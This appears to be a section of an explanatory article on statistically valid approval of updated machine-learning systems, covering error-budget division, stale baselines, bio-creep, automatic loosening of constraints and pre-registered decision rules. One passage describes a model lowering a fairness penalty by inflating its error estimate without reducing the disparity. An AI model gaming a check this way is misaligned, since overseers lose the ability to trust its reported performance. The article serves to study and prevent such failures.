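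The first remedy is to test every attempt on fresh data. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme case of what can happen otherwise, in which an agent makes the right decision on every stored test case and the wrong one on everything else. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) offers a compromise for developers who can't keep collecting data. Developers see only whether each new version passed, which limits how much they can learn about the test set, and the paper's procedures control the probability of ever approving an unacceptable version.

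Fresh data alone doesn't solve the 40% problem, so the developer also has to divide the error budget among the attempts. Sun and colleagues give attempt number r a share of 6/(π²r²) of the total. With a total budget of 5%, the first attempt gets 3%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. The shares never total more than 5%, so the developer doesn't have to fix the number of attempts in advance. However, each test is stricter than the last. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the tenth attempt needs about 2.7 times as much data as a single test at 5% to get the same allowance.

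One test of the divided budget used two agents that a language model kept revising, with a target error rate of 5%. When every revision went live without a check, the agents' error rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%. With the divided budget, the error rates stayed at or below 4.5%, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best valid revisions would have given them. In the skill registry, dividing the budget among an author's resubmissions cut the 42.4% rate to 2.4%.

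If the developer is testing the same candidate again, e-values or a confidence sequence let them keep adding data to one continuous test instead of starting over, but this can take more examples. By the formula in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026), a system with a 5% risk limit and a 5% error budget needs 138 examples before the method can return anything useful. A fixed test with an exact bound can pass a system with no failures after 59 examples.

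A continuous test also needs a rule for giving up. Chettupalli and Dingari run a second bet that a skill's benefit is too small to matter, and they reject the skill if that bet wins enough. This can't increase false passes, because it only removes candidates. They set the benefit threshold for giving up above the one for passing, because otherwise a skill that makes no difference would almost never trigger the rule and the test would run to its maximum length.

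Neither remedy helps if the baseline is out of date. When the simulated registry compared new results with a stored baseline that no longer matched current conditions, it admitted useless skills 65% to 99% of the time, even with the valid tests. The developer has to run the old and new systems side by side. Conditions can also change after a system passes. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) handles this by starting new tests in parallel, so that certificates can rest on recent observations, and by dividing one error budget among all the tests.

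Relative requirements can also let small declines add up. If each new version may be up to 1 point worse than the last, ten versions could each truly meet the requirement and still leave the system 10 points worse. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this "bio-creep". Comparing every version with the original as well as with its predecessor prevents it.

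### Letting the algorithm loosen the limits

*Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) proposes a way to avoid "no solution found" altogether. The user sets a penalty for loosening the requirements, and during training the algorithm loosens each one until the penalty for loosening it a little more would equal the gain in performance. For example, if the penalty for loosening by u points is u², it rises at a rate of 2u per point. If each point of loosening improves the main objective by 6, the algorithm stops at 3 points, where 2u = 6.

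Unlike elastic relaxation, the algorithm of Hounie and colleagues will also loosen a requirement that some model could have met, if meeting it would greatly reduce performance.

Letting the training algorithm loosen requirements makes sense when nobody knows the right limit. In one experiment, models learned to recognise randomly rotated handwritten digits while being required to cope with several kinds of distortion. The algorithm loosened the requirements most for distortions that didn't occur in the data. Accuracy was 95.4%, compared with 94.6% when the limits were fixed.

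A safety limit is different, because it often exists to protect the cases that are hard to protect. In a second experiment, many clients, such as hospitals or phones, trained a shared model on their own data, and the requirement was that no client should do much worse than the average. The algorithm loosened this requirement most for clients with many examples of rare classes. On one set of clothing images, the researchers ranked the clients by accuracy under each method and compared equal ranks. The new method did better at 92% of the ranks, by up to 4.8 points, but at the others accuracy fell by as much as 23.3 points. The researchers say the method should sacrifice outliers for the majority. If the outliers were the bank's smaller group, sacrificing them would defeat the purpose of the requirement.

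Automatic relaxation can also loosen a requirement when less is known about safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a filter that corrects a machine's unsafe actions but permits larger violations when its estimate of safety is more uncertain, whereas more uncertainty makes a safety check harder to pass. By the paper's formula, if the filter allows half of a violation at one level of uncertainty, it allows nine tenths when the uncertainty triples.

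*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* notes that if a training penalty divides a disparity by its estimated error, the model can lower the penalty by inflating the error without reducing the disparity. The paper's method prevents this by treating the error threshold as a constant in each training step.

The user controls the penalty for loosening each requirement, and could set it high enough that the algorithm won't loosen certain requirements. Even so, the algorithm's relaxed limits are best used as information about the trade-offs each requirement imposes. The final check should keep the original limits until someone with the authority to change them does so.

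### What to run while the answer is undecided

When an update fails, the usual fallback is to keep the system already in use, as Sun and colleagues do. Their initial version is a standard statistical procedure if its error rate is provably within the limit, and otherwise a version that refers every decision to a person.

A developer can also move part of the way to the new system. *Conformal Policy Control* limits how much more often the new system may take any action than the trusted one does. It starts close to the trusted system and relaxes the limit only as far as the data show that the risk stays within the user's tolerance. In an experiment on designing protein-like sequences, when this control was absent, more than 80% of the designs soon broke a constraint. Moderate control reduced the violations and slightly improved the best designs, because the system wasted fewer attempts on designs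 that couldn't work.

All of this assumes that the trusted system deserves trust. Suppose the bank's existing scorecard approves 75% of repayers in the larger group and 62% in the smaller one. The gap is 13 points, and its lower confidence bound is above 7, so the scorecard clearly breaks the 5-point limit. The candidate has not been shown to meet that limit, but its gap is at most about 6 points at the same confidence. If the bank kept the scorecard because the candidate failed the check, it would be choosing the system known to be worse on this requirement.

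Running no system can also do harm. A chatbot that declines a dangerous question usually does little harm, but a bank that stops lending turns away everyone who would have repaid.

The bank could use the candidate as a temporary replacement if it has also compared the two systems on the other requirements. It should record this as an exception, with an expiry date and closer human review, because being better than the scorecard doesn't mean the candidate has passed.

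### The costs of a wrong diagnosis

Suppose the bank wrongly decides that its revised specification is impossible and raises the limit for repayers from 5 points to 10. A model could then refuse 500 more of every 10,000 repayers in the smaller group and still pass, and those people wouldn't know that the limit had changed. If the bank instead wrongly assumes that more data will help, it pays for thousands of defaults in a trial that can't succeed, and the cost appears in its accounts. A company that weighs only such costs will therefore declare requirements impossible too readily.

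A rough calculation can correct for this. Let p be the probability that no available model meets the specification. Loosening the limit is the better choice only if p times the loss from a futile search exceeds (1 − p) times the loss from weakening a sound requirement. If the second loss is ten times the first, p must be above 91%. In the earlier example with planted solutions, 20 successes out of 20 would justify a p of only 87% after a failure on the real task, which is too low. With 59 successes out of 59, a p of 95% would be justified, and loosening the limit would be the better choice.

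The developer should settle these costs, and the other rules, before seeing any results, because afterwards it is too easy to find a reason why the limit was too strict or the sample too small. The rules should cover the limits, the bound, the sample size, the number of attempts and their shares of the error budget, when to give up, what to run meanwhile, who may loosen which requirement, and what counts as an inconclusive result. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026), which studied whether cutting off network access makes an evaluation reject working code, set conditions for three outcomes. The study would pass only with at least 200 usable cases and a loss rate of at least 3%, among other conditions. A complete sample below those thresholds counted as a failure, and too many broken controls made the result inconclusive.

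The rules should also cover the random seed, because a developer who could choose among reruns could often get the recommendation they wanted. When Tomar reran complete fairness audits with different seeds, which also changed the sampled data, the recommended method changed in 53.8% of comparisons.

Outsiders also need a way to verify that the developer followed the rules. In Chettupalli and Dingari's scheme, the registry first logs a fingerprint of the skill, then commits to the test's settings and a secret number. The test questions depend on that secret and on a public random number generated later, so neither side can match the skill and the questions to each other in advance. Every commitment stays on the public log, so abandoned tests remain visible. The scheme still fails if the tester leaks the secret to the author.

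Fixed rules will sometimes turn out to be wrong, as the bank's original limits did. The bank can still amend them, but it should publish the change, apply it only to later tests and use fresh data for those tests.
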